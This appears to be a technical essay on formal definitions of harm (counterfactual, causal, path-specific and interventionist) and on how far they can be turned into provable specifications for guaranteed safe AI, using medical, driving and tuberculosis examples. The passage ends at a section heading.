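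The causal definition can give quite different harm rates from counterfactual harm. For the two treatments with the same recovery rate, *Quantifying Harm* takes recovery as the default and finds that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% under counterfactual harm. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of its patients, and all of those deaths count as harm because the treatment preempts whatever the disease would have done. Treatment 1 fails to save a fifth of its patients, and the four in five of them who would have recovered on treatment 2 count as harmed.

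By the same method, giving no treatment harms 46% of patients. Half of all patients die without treatment, and the method counts all of them as harmed except the 8% of that half whom neither treatment would have saved. This answers the objection that a doctor who treats nobody would harm nobody.

Richens and colleagues object that the method compares each patient's outcome with the outcome under the best action for that patient, when a doctor usually cannot know in advance which action is best. Medical researchers normally measure a drug's harm against a placebo. If some patients would have done better on a different drug, researchers call the first drug less effective for them, not harmful. The objection is reasonable for a drug label, but a hospital deciding between the two treatments has good reason to count patients whom the other treatment would have saved.

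### The simplified definition for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues), which Halpern also co-authored, gives a simpler version of the definition in an appendix. H1 and H2 are the same, but "causes" is defined by the but-for test, so W is in effect always empty. The appendix notes that the full definition of causation is more complicated.

With that change, an action harms someone if she ends up below the default and some alternative would have left her better off. Equivalently, she is below the default and her counterfactual harm is positive for at least one choice of default action. Richens and colleagues describe strict harm in nearly these terms but overlook ties, where actual causation matters. The table compares the definitions, using "do nothing" or "no heart attack" as the default for counterfactual harm.

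| Case | Counterfactual harm | Simplified definition | Causal harm | Strict causal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack just before a cannonball | no | no | yes | yes |
| Drone bombs refugees who face a slightly worse death | no | no | yes | no |
| Car hits fence, and could only have done nothing | no | no | yes | no |
| Car hits fence, and could have alerted Bob | no | yes | yes | yes |

The simplified definition handles Bob's complaint well, but it fails in cases of preemption. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account moments before another thief would have, and the agent could not have stopped that thief, then under this definition the agent has not harmed the account's owner. This gap could matter more as the number of AI agents grows, because each could escape blame for damage that another was about to do.

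Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" that developers could put into a specification and verify against a world model. But they add that covering utilities and downstream effects in a complex model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### From a verdict to a provable property

H1 to H3 determine, after the fact, whether one action in one context caused harm. A proof has to cover what a system will do in contexts nobody has observed yet. Combining the two papers can turn the definition into a property that covers such contexts, though the formula below appears in neither paper.

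*Quantifying Harm* represents a policy as the equation for the action variable. Once the policy π is part of the model in this way, each context determines the action, the outcome and whether the action harms the person. The model also has a probability distribution over contexts, so the probability of harm is

P(harm under π) = Σ Pr(c), summed over every context c in which π's action harms the person

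and the specification requires P(harm under π) ≤ ε. In the notation of GS AI, the score φ(π, W) is 1 minus this probability, where W is now the world model. If modellers know only a set of possible distributions over contexts, the verifier uses the one that makes harm most likely. Replacing "harms" with "strictly harms" gives the stricter notion, and replacing Pr(c) with Pr(c) × QH gives the expected amount of harm.

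A verifier can show that an action harms someone in a context by finding one alternative and one set of variables that satisfy the conditions, but to show that the action doesn't harm them, it has to rule out every combination of alternative and set, which can take a lot of computation. The verifier can still get a sound upper bound without resolving every context by counting the unresolved ones as harmful, though this makes the bound looser.

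The choice between harm and strict harm matters even in a small model. Suppose a stationary car blocks the road on one trip in 10,000. If alerted, one driver in five would avoid it and the rest would crash into it, and the self-driving car cannot tell which kind of driver it has. With the utilities from Bob's case and a default of 1, the model gives:

| What the car does when the road is blocked | Harm, per 10,000 trips | Strict harm, per 10,000 trips |
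|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Alerts the driver | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Steering into the fence is the sensible policy because it leaves every driver with the milder injury, whereas alerting leaves four in five with the worse one. A limit of 0.5 on strict harm would allow only the fence, but a limit of 0.9 on harm would allow only the alert. Taking severity into account still favors the alert, since the expected amount of harm each time the road is blocked is 0.5 for the fence and 0.4 for the alert.

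The mistake arises because AC2 allows the injury at the fence to be compared with escaping both collisions, which no action could have achieved for most of these drivers. Strict harm avoids this mistake because H3 requires the comparison to use what the alternative would really have led to. This makes strict harm the better candidate for a specification, although under it the drone would not count as causing harm whenever the rebels' methods were even slightly crueller than the bomb.

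*Quantifying Harm* also proposes replacing Pr(c) with a weight that reflects how people treat risk. In one of its examples, driving at the speed limit causes a fatal accident once in a million trips, and driving 20% slower halves that risk. Most people still prefer the speed limit, which makes sense if they treat such small probabilities as zero. Such a weight may describe drivers well, but a safety specification should use the actual probabilities because it exists largely to control small ones.

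Other researchers have put limits on harm in related ways. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) is about software that helps human experts make predictions. It looks for settings that keep the expected counterfactual harm below a user-chosen bound, and notes that identifying those settings from observational data requires further assumptions. Bellot and colleagues define an expected causal harm relative to a baseline decision, but calculate it in an AI system's internal model of the world rather than in one that people have written and audited.

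In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) come closest to the construction above. They treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave open whether to use the definition from Beckers and colleagues or the one from Richens and colleagues. Because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, they weight each theory by how plausible it is given the data, then look for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. Under certain conditions, this cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, and a verifier can block any action for which the estimate exceeds a limit.

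One of those conditions is that the true theory is among the candidates. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the theories are transition models and harm depends only on the state that follows an action. Causal harm does not fit this example because it depends on what other actions would have led to in the same context. Their general framework allows the probability of harm to be any function of the theory, so it could accommodate causal harm if the theories were structural causal models.

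### Choosing causal paths instead

Richens and colleagues handle preemption, as in their case of the two thieves, with the path-specific version of counterfactual harm. Whoever measures the harm selects some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. Variables respond along those paths as if the default action had occurred, while influences along all other paths keep their actual values.

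For Batman, the default is no heart attack, and the modeller blocks the path by which his heart stopping prevents the cannonball from killing him. K then stays at 0, he survives in the counterfactual, and the harm is 1. Blocking this path has the same effect as putting K into the set W. But in causal harm, any set W that satisfies AC2 is enough, whereas path-specific harm depends on which paths the modeller blocks.

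Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. They note that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to select the paths, and they call for a more principled analysis if paths are to play this role. This matters for safety proofs because a developer whose system fails the specification could look for a selection of paths under which it passes.

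Richens and colleagues reply that a question about harm has to specify which causal paths to count, as it does when statisticians measure the effect of a treatment. If patients in a trial's control group receive extra care, the treatment's total benefit differs from its direct benefit, and both are valid measures. They think harm is similar. The shot that spares a captive death by torture is directly harmful but not harmful overall, and a single formula for every case would leave out one of these facts.

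They also argue that causal harm is too permissive, because it allows any choice of W. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank has to decide whether to swim out to him. If the officer tries, one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier. If he doesn't, another will. He stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. If W contains the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, then when we suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. By this definition, the officer has therefore harmed him, although no attempt could have saved him. H3 doesn't rule this out, because without W held fixed the soldier dies whether or not the officer tries, so the harm is strict.

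In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues concede that actual causation is "not yet a fully solved problem" and give a simpler example. An officer can order two soldiers to shoot someone, but one of them is a spy who will shoot only if the order isn't given, so the victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gave the order, but much less so if he didn't. Yet the two cases have the same causal structure, and the definition treats them alike. Beckers and colleagues mention that a moral difference between giving an order and withholding one could be used to separate the cases, but they set the problem aside.

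A specification that counts too many actions as harmful is safer than one that counts too few, because the proof still holds if a policy passes a test that is too strict. But the specification gives no guidance when every policy fails. An AI system in the officer's position would face this problem, since both of its options count as strictly harming the victim. The specification would then need another rule about which causal paths, or which kinds of action, the system should be held responsible for.

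## Can a world model determine what would have happened otherwise?

Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in a structural causal model, but their formal definition of GS AI uses a transition model, which contains no contexts. They don't explain how to get from one to the other.

Under the formal definition, the same policy in the same world model always gets the same score. But a treatment can cause different amounts of harm in two patient populations with the same transition model, so no score calculated from that model alone can measure harm correctly in both.

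Dalrymple and colleagues clearly want specifications that can cover harm. They list counterfactual queries among the things a specification may contain, along with hyperproperties, which are requirements on several runs of a system taken together. "Changing one user's password never changes what other users see" is a hyperproperty, because a single run can't violate it. Harm is similar, since identifying it requires comparing a run in which the system acts with a run in which it takes the default action. But a verifier needs information about which runs to pair, and a transition model doesn't contain it.

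A better transition model doesn't necessarily help determine what would have happened otherwise. Merging all patients into a single state called "ill" can keep every survival rate exactly right while discarding who is allergic and who is robust. Current learned world models are even further from what a proof about harm requires. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that they predict well but often leave out causal dependencies, and announces an alternative called Structural Causal World Models.

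The formal definition does allow a way around this problem. It separates states from observations, so a state can include facts that nobody observes. A modeller could record in each patient's state whether she is robust, whether she is resistant and whether she is allergic, and make every transition deterministic. Running the same hidden state under two actions would then give both outcomes, and the transition model would in effect be a structural causal model. The difficulty is finding out what the hidden facts are.

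### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions that can be answered from records, such as how often patients who take a drug recover. Doing covers the effects of actions, such as how often patients would recover if everyone took the drug, which can be answered with a randomised trial. Imagining covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who died after taking the drug would have lived without it. Questions about harm belong to this third layer, but a transition model gives only the effects of actions, which belong to the second.

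Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that answers from one layer almost never settle every question in the layer above. The top two layers, experiments and counterfactuals, collapse into one for a structural causal model if every other model that agrees with it about the result of every possible experiment also agrees with it about every counterfactual. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any such collapse happens form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them. Even unlimited experiments on unlimited numbers of people would therefore almost always leave several models that fit all the results but disagree about some counterfactual.

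However, the disagreement does not always concern harm. For example, if a drug cures everyone who takes it, the cure rate alone proves that it kills nobody. How much the experiments leave open about harm has to be worked out case by case.

### Calculating the range

Take the two treatments with the same recovery rate, and suppose the verifier knows only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. There are four kinds of patient. If h is the share whom the treatment kills but who would have lived without it, the two survival rates fix the other shares:

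| Untreated | Treated | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 0.5 − h |
| dies | lives | 0.3 + h |
| lives | dies | h |
| dies | dies | 0.2 − h |

The first and third rows must add up to 0.5, the first and second to 0.8, and all four to 1. No share can be negative, so h can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The true value of h is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A verifier that has only the survival rates must report 0.2 for both, because any lower figure would be too low for some model that fits the data.

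In general, if p₀ is the probability of a good outcome under the default and p₁ the probability under the action, then

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

These bounds follow from a result of Maurice Fréchet about any two events whose separate probabilities are known. The two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, and they must sometimes happen together if their probabilities add up to more than 1. Here the events are "would do well under the default" and "does badly under the action". Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds of this kind for questions of causation in 2000.

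When the default is usually safe and injuries under the system's policy are rare, the upper bound is awkward for safety because the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁ is then 1 − p₁, the injury rate. Using the bound to limit harm therefore means limiting injuries, whether or not the default would have caused them. The comparison with the default matters only where the default is likely to go badly. In the case of Bob and the safety fence, doing nothing was certain to injure him, so p₀ is 0. If utility records only whether he is injured, the transition model is enough to prove that steering into the fence did no counterfactual harm.

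Bellot and colleagues apply such bounds to an AI system's own assessment of harm. They assume that the system predicts the effects of its decisions correctly and that each outcome is either good or bad. In their proof, the harm the system expects equals h, the probability that the default would turn out well and the decision badly. But the formula they print gives the range for the probability that both turn out well. If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with it, that formula gives 0.3 to 0.5, although harm cannot exceed 0.2 when only 20% of treated patients die. The step in their proof gives 0 to 0.2. Observing the system's behaviour and its results therefore at least sets an upper limit on the harm it expects to cause.

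### What narrows the range

Statisticians often assume *monotonicity*, which here means that the treatment never leaves anyone worse off. This makes h equal 0, but assuming it in a proof about harm is circular, and for treatment 2 it is false. Physics can sometimes justify the assumption. For a car at a given distance from an obstacle, braking harder never makes it hit the obstacle faster on any given road surface. A verifier can prove this from the equations of motion, but a verifier that has those equations no longer needs the bounds.

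Measuring more about each person can also narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose a test identifies everyone who is allergic to treatment 2. All the allergic patients die if treated and half of them would live untreated, so the harm among them is exactly 0.5. Nobody else dies after treatment 2, and a fifth of patients are allergic, so the overall harm is exactly 0.1.

A test for resistance to treatment 1 does not narrow the range of possible harm. Resistant patients have a 50% survival rate with or without the treatment, so the harm among them could be anything from 0 to 0.5. They make up 40% of patients, and the overall range is still 0 to 0.2. A test for robustness would determine the harm exactly, because robust patients always survive treatment 1 and the others never survive without it.

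The difference comes from the width of the range, which equals the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁. A measurement is most useful if it sorts people into groups in which the outcome of at least one action is nearly certain. Developers trying to prove that a system does no harm would therefore want different data from developers who only want to forecast average outcomes accurately.

Data on people's own choices can also lower the upper bound on h, as Tian and Pearl showed. Patients whom a treatment would harm die if they choose it and live if they decline it. So h can't exceed the share of all patients who choose treatment and die, plus the share who decline it and live. If those shares are 5% and 10%, the upper bound falls from 0.2 to 0.15. This works because people may know things about their own condition that no test has recorded.

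### Random seeds

A modeller can also remove the range by building a single answer into the model. Dalrymple and colleagues favour world models written as *probabilistic programs*, which are ordinary programs that draw random numbers. They suggest that language models could write many of these programs. If a program stores its random numbers, or the seed that generates them, anyone can rerun it with a different action but the same numbers. The program is then a structural causal model, with the stored numbers as its context.

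Here are three ways to program the same trial, where u and v are random numbers between 0 and 1:

| An untreated patient lives if | A treated patient lives if | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| u < 0.5 | u < 0.8 | 0 |
| u < 0.5 | v < 0.8 | 0.1 |
| u < 0.5 | u ≥ 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three programs reproduce the survival rates exactly, so no trial of the treatment can distinguish between them. A programmer who cares only about averages might reuse u in both lines just to save a step. A proof that the first program causes no harm would be valid, but it would depend on that reuse of u.

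The choice becomes harder to see in a longer simulation. Suppose a delivery robot turns left when the default was to turn right, and it meets different people on each route. If the program draws its random numbers in sequence, the tenth number might determine whether a cyclist brakes on one route and whether a child looks up on the other. Rerunning the program with the same seed would then reuse the cyclist's number for the child. Giving each person a separate seed is more sensible, but the modeller must still decide whether a person would get the same random number if the robot met them a minute later.

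Seeds are less arbitrary when they stand for something measurable. If u is the level of an antibody in the patient's blood, researchers can check whether patients with low levels are the ones who die after treatment.

### Which counterfactuals can experiments sample?

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) asked which counterfactual distributions an experimenter could sample directly rather than infer from a model. Their basic assumption is that a person, or any other unit of study, can go through a given causal process only once. A doctor can't give a patient a drug, observe the result, then turn back time and withhold it. Even an antidote wouldn't return the patient to the same condition as before the drug.

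Experimenters can still go beyond an ordinary trial by asking each patient which treatment she would choose and then assigning one at random. This shows how people inclined towards one treatment fare on another. Experimenters can also change the input to one process while leaving the others alone. In one example, auditors edit the colour of a car in traffic footage to test whether an automated system issues speeding tickets partly based on colour. The edit does not change how other drivers reacted to the real car.

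Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that takes any causal diagram and any counterfactual distribution and decides whether some sequence of such steps can sample from that distribution. In another example, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. If the college shows the two models different names on the same application, it samples from the joint distribution of the admission decision under one apparent race and the aid decision under another, which is a cross-world quantity. In simulations, nearly half of 1,000 classifiers trained with single-world fairness measures still had a disparity above 5% on the cross-world measure. Classifiers trained on the cross-world measure nearly always stayed within that limit.

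Counterfactual harm, however, depends on the joint distribution of the same person's outcomes under two different actions. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no experiment can sample this distribution, whatever the causal diagram and however fine the experimenter's control. Experiments can still narrow the range of possible values for the harm. A patient's stated preference can be used like any other measurement that divides patients into groups, and Raghavan and Bareinboim mention tighter bounds from such data as a question for future research.

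Their assumption that each process runs only once fits people better than it fits software. An engineer can restore a database from a snapshot, including its random seeds, and let an AI agent take a different action. If only the database is at risk, the engineer can observe both outcomes and measure the harm directly instead of bounding it. This doesn't work once the damage reaches a customer, because the engineer can't return her to her earlier state.

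### Estimating harm by assuming a correlation

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes a relationship between the two outcomes and then estimates harm from ordinary data. Its method subtracts a penalty for the harm rate from each recorded outcome and trains a policy on the adjusted figures. One main assumption is that the recorded state includes everything that influences both the choice of action and what follows. The other is that the two outcomes are related by a *copula*, a formula that joins two separate distributions into a joint one, with a correlation ρ that the researcher chooses.

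For the commonly used Gaussian copula with normally distributed outcomes, the share of people in state x who do worse under action a than under the reference action a′ is

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and r′ are the average outcomes under a and a′, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Data can supply everything in the formula except ρ. The paper acknowledges this and recommends trying a range of values.

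The choice of ρ can greatly change the harm rate. Suppose the action is better by 1 unit on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 31% if ρ is −1, 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and 0 if ρ is 1, since everyone then gains exactly one unit. The outcomes could also be related in ways that no Gaussian copula describes, so 31% is not a sound upper bound. Allowing every possible relation raises the worst case to about 62%, although many of those losses could be tiny.

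The paper tests the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. A policy trained to ignore harm achieves an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With ρ set to 0 and the strongest penalty, the harm-aware policy reduces the harm rate to 6.5% but lowers the average outcome by about 16%, to 5.10. With ρ set to 1 and the same penalty, the harm rate is 7.7% and the average outcome is 5.07.

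These similar results are weak evidence that ρ hardly matters. By the formula, changing ρ should normally change the harm rate of a fixed policy, but the paper lists the same rate of 26.8% for the harm-ignoring policy at every value of ρ, and the rates for random treatment and past practice don't change either. The method may well help find gentler treatments, but a verifier couldn't use its estimates as a guarantee. The paper's theorem limits how far the learned policy's harm can differ from that of the best policy, but it assumes that the estimated harm rates are close to the true ones, which requires the right ρ.

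### People whose behaviour the model leaves open

The bounds also work when the survival rates are intervals rather than exact values. If 40% to 60% of patients survive untreated and 75% to 85% survive with treatment, the harm is at most 0.25. The bounds are hard to apply when the model contains no probabilities at all.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification for each one. This is a sensible way to prove that a car never hits anyone. But for harm, the verifier has to consider what the person does in two worlds, and the model has to determine how her behaviour in one relates to her behaviour in the other.

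Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. An approaching car can slow down or keep its speed, and keeping its speed is the default. If she stays where she is, she is unhurt and her utility is 1. If she steps out, the slower car gives her a minor injury, with utility 0.5, and the faster car a serious one, with utility 0. If her behaviour may differ freely between the two worlds, there are four combinations:

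| If the car slows down | If the car keeps its speed | Harm from slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| she stays | she stays | 0 |
| she steps out | she steps out | 0 |
| she stays | she steps out | 0 |
| she steps out | she stays | 0.5 |

The worst-case harm of slowing down is 0.5, even though slowing down is safer for anyone who behaves the same way in both worlds. If the verifier lets her step out in the actual world and stay put in the alternative, the default of keeping the same speed has a harm of 1 compared with itself, when by definition it should be 0. The calculated figures are still upper bounds, but they reflect only how badly she could get hurt and again leave out the comparison with the default.

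The model could link the two worlds by giving each pedestrian a hidden type, which belongs to the context, and an equation that determines what she does from her type and what she sees. The verifier would then consider every type, but use the same type in both worlds. This corrects the default's harm to 0, since a pedestrian who sees the same thing in both worlds does the same thing in both.

It doesn't remove the last row of the table, because a pedestrian who steps out only when a car slows down is a possible type. Such pedestrians are realistic, since people often take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. A modeller could exclude them by assuming that pedestrians ignore the car, but the proof would then miss a real way that slowing down can hurt someone. A weaker assumption is that people behave identically until they could notice a difference between the two worlds.

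After that point, the model needs some limit on how they respond, which ordinary observation can supply. If at most one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out in front of a slowing car, then at most one in 1,000 can do so *because* it slowed. By Fréchet's bound again, the expected harm of slowing down is therefore at most 0.0005. A verifier doesn't need a full theory of how pedestrians think if someone has counted how often they step out in front of slowing cars.

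### Is there always an answer to find?

All of these methods treat the missing outcome as a fact that nobody observed. Peet and Pitcovski question whether there is such a fact if the laws of physics involve chance, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold. Suppose someone dies at 20. In nearly all the closest worlds where she survives, her life is worth living, but in a few, a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in constant pain. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, all these worlds are equally close to ours, so it is indeterminate whether her death was terrible for her or a blessing. The same goes for almost any event.

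The freak events matter less in a calculation of expected harm, which weights each alternative by its probability, so a one-in-a-trillion disaster barely changes the total. Philosophers have proposed similar fixes, such as considering only what happens in most of the closest worlds, or treating worlds with freak events as more distant. Peet and Pitcovski argue that these fixes fail when the freak event happens in the actual world.

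In their example, a man's life is heading for a total value of −100. A process begins that would raise the total to 150, but an event E stops it. A freak event that could not have happened without E then brings his total to 200. E has benefited him by 50, because he would have had 150 without it. If E had not occurred, he would have had 150, and it would have been true that E would have left him with −100, since freak events almost never happen. The absence of E would therefore have benefited him by 250, five times as much as E actually did, even though he is better off with E.

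A structural causal model avoids this result. It puts the freak event's cause into the context, so the event follows whenever E occurs in that context, and the comparison gives 50 in both directions. But this means stipulating that a chance event would have turned out the same way if history had gone differently, as a programmer does by reusing a random seed. A patient has an allergy before anyone treats her, and doctors can look for it. If her survival depended on pure chance, there might be nothing to look for, and the harm might have no true value between 0 and 0.2. The upper bound would still be somewhat useful, because it never exceeds the death rate under treatment.

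## Can a specification avoid comparing an outcome with its alternative?

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person otherwise, so a specification might avoid comparing that with the actual outcome. It could instead compare average outcomes with and without the system, or limit the probability of a bad outcome, whatever its cause. Both approaches need only single-world quantities, which a verifier can calculate from a transition model.

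### Interventionist harm

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) define a treatment as causing *interventionist harm* if patients with the same relevant features have lower average utility with the treatment than without it. The relevant features are those that doctors have measured and for which they know whether the treatment raises or lowers average utility.

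Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this fits medical practice. A doctor meets the standard of care by prescribing a drug that trials have found to be as good as the usual one, even if some patients who die on it would have lived on the usual one. If "first, do no harm" means meeting that standard, it does not require doctors to avoid all counterfactual harm.

As a specification, interventionist harm would limit the average loss

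L = E[U | ā, x] − E[U | a, x]

A theorem by Richens and colleagues that links benefit and harm to average utility implies that L equals expected harm minus expected benefit. A proof that expected counterfactual harm is at most ε therefore also proves that L is at most ε, but a proof that L is at most ε does not prove the same for harm. For the treatment that cures 80% of patients and kills the rest through an allergy, L is −0.3, even though one patient in ten would have lived untreated but dies from the treatment.

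Better information about patients narrows this gap. If doctors can test for the allergy, L among allergic patients is 0.5, and the treatment causes interventionist harm in that group. If the measured features predicted every outcome with certainty, the two kinds of harm would be the same.

### The case of the men who decline a drug

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that averages can leave out what a doctor most needs to know. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) work through Mueller and Pearl's main example to attack it. In a trial of an imaginary drug, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover, and the figures are the same for men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Together, the two sets of data show that the drug harms no women, while 21% of men would recover without it but not with it.

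Outside the trial, 49% of all men took the drug and recovered. The trial shows that 49% would recover if every man took it. The men who choose the drug already account for all of those recoveries, so a man who would decline it never recovers on it. The same reasoning for untreated men completes the table:

| Men who would | Share of men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
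| choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| decline the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |

A regulator who saw only the trial would think the drug was equally safe for both sexes. This is a strong reason to look beyond the overall average.

Dawid and Senn reply by counting recoveries. Suppose doctors don't know what a man would have chosen, and treat him only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. These probabilities are 0.49 and 0.21 for men, so no man gets the drug and the recovery rate falls from 49% to 21%. Among all rules that use the same information, treating whenever treatment improves the average outcome produces the most recoveries. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude more generally that "more people will die" if policymakers optimise counterfactual utilities. They add that no patient learns whether a treatment harmed him in this counterfactual sense, so nobody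 can check such a policy directly against its results.

The argument about lives applies to constraints as well as objectives. A specification that limited counterfactual harm to 10% would also keep the drug from every man, so 28 fewer men in every 100 would recover.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, think it is up to the decision-maker whether to accept such a drawback. In their example, a judge can release an arrestee or set cash bail. Five in six arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and six in seven would with bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives harm done by the state twice the weight of the crimes the state prevents will choose release, despite the higher rearrest rate. With the same numbers and weights,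 a player of Russian roulette would prefer a revolver with six chambers to one with seven, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues conclude that the weights must suit the situation.

For the drug, doctors can do better than treating all men or none by asking each man what he would choose and following his answer. This raises the recovery rate to 70% and harms nobody. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) makes this its main reply to Mueller and Pearl, arguing that a patient's intention is a relevant feature and that the men who would decline the drug suffer interventionist harm if they get it. The paper also proves a general result for yes-or-no treatments and outcomes. Whenever trial data, alone or combined with data on people's own choices, prove that a treatment harms anyone, the same data show interventionist harm, overall or in one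 of the groups defined by intention.

The result is of limited use for safety proofs because it concerns lower bounds on harm, and a safety proof needs an upper bound. If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, neither analysis detects any harm, yet the treatment could be killing up to 20% of all patients, each of whom would have lived without it.

Combining the two kinds of data is also risky, because it assumes that people inside and outside the trial are alike. Dawid and Senn cite TARGET, a trial of painkillers for osteoarthritis with two sub-studies that followed nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two sub-studies differed in important ways at the start, and results differed between the sub-studies even for patients taking the same drug.

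### Treatments that run in a circle

A different objection to counterfactual harm arises when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis. They rank the outcomes from 1 to 6: death within a year, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. If utility is simply the rank, all three options have the same average:

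| Option | Outcomes | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one patient in six, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five patients in six, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if she gets outcome 2 instead of 4. The figures do not show which outcome each patient would get under each treatment, but the share of patients for whom this happens must be between a third and a half. Weak antibiotics are worse than strong ones only for patients who get 3 instead of 5, which is also between a third and a half. But weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for everyone who gets 3 instead of 4, which is between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients.

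A doctor who switches whenever the new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Comparing averages cannot produce this cycle, because each option has a single average.

A verifier could have the same problem. Suppose a developer updates an AI system's policy every month, and the verifier approves an update if it helps at least as many people as it harms compared with the previous policy. Even if the verifier applies this rule without error, two approved updates could leave most people worse off than they were under the original policy.

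It is also not enough to limit the share of people each update leaves worse off, because these shares can add up. Anyone who is worse off after two updates than before them must have lost out in at least one, so the combined share can be as large as the sum of the two. If each update leaves at most 1 person in 1,000 worse off, a hundred updates could leave 1 in 10 worse off than under the original policy. Expected losses can add up in the same way. To prevent this, the verifier has to compare every new policy with the original as well as with its predecessor.

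Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to a rule that counts patients but ignores how much each gains or loses. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss. It can avoid the circle if the current policy is the default and the verifier approves a replacement only when the replacement's harm-penalised utility is higher. Each replacement must then raise average utility by more than λ times the expected harm, so average utility rises with each approval and the verifier can never return to an earlier policy. In the tuberculosis example, the verifier would keep whichever option it started with.

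Koch and colleagues attribute the problem to splitting one choice among three options into three pairwise choices. A utility function that depends on a patient's outcomes under all three options together gives a consistent ranking, though adding or removing an option may change how the others rank. They also prove that a pairwise rule that treats both options alike, with neither as the default, avoids circular rankings for every possible pairing of outcomes only if it is equivalent to comparing average utilities.

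Averages also have a weakness, because someone has to assign numbers to the outcomes. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed, even though both scales rank the outcomes the same way. Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three options.

### Limiting bad outcomes

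A specification can also limit harm without comparing anything. Under the causal definition, an action harms someone only if her outcome is worse than the default utility d. Every case of harm is therefore a case of a bad outcome, and

P(harm) ≤ P(u(o) < d)

Counterfactual harm has a similar limit. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a person can lose at most 1 minus her actual utility, so E[h] ≤ 1 − E[U]. When people are either injured (utility 0) or uninjured (utility 1), this limit is the probability of injury.

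The limit on bad outcomes does not depend on which default action, alternatives or causal paths the modeller chooses. A developer can't meet it by leaving "alert the driver" out of the model, because an injury at the fence counts either way. The limit also covers the drone that bombs refugees whom the rebels were about to kill, and two AI systems that each do something fatal to the same person at the same moment. People who disagree about the definition of harm could all accept a proof that a system stays within the limit.

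A specification can limit counterfactual harm without comparing an outcome with its alternative. In the two patient populations with the same recovery rates but different hidden facts, each treatment kills 20% of patients. A proof that deaths do not exceed 20% is valid in both populations, and it limits counterfactual harm to 20% in both. Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that maximising any objective based only on outcomes is needlessly harmful in some environments, but this does not rule out such a specification, because a specification only rejects policies and does not set what the system maximises.

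The same example does show that no single-world specification can tell the two treatments apart. A limit of 15% on deaths would rule out both, including the one that harms nobody. A limit of 25% would allow both, and the system might pick the needlessly harmful one, though the harm could not exceed the limit. A limit on bad outcomes errs by rejecting harmless policies, but a limit on interventionist harm can make the more dangerous error of allowing harmful ones, because L is −0.3 for both treatments in both populations, whether or not the treatment kills anyone who would have lived.

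### Deaths the system did not cause

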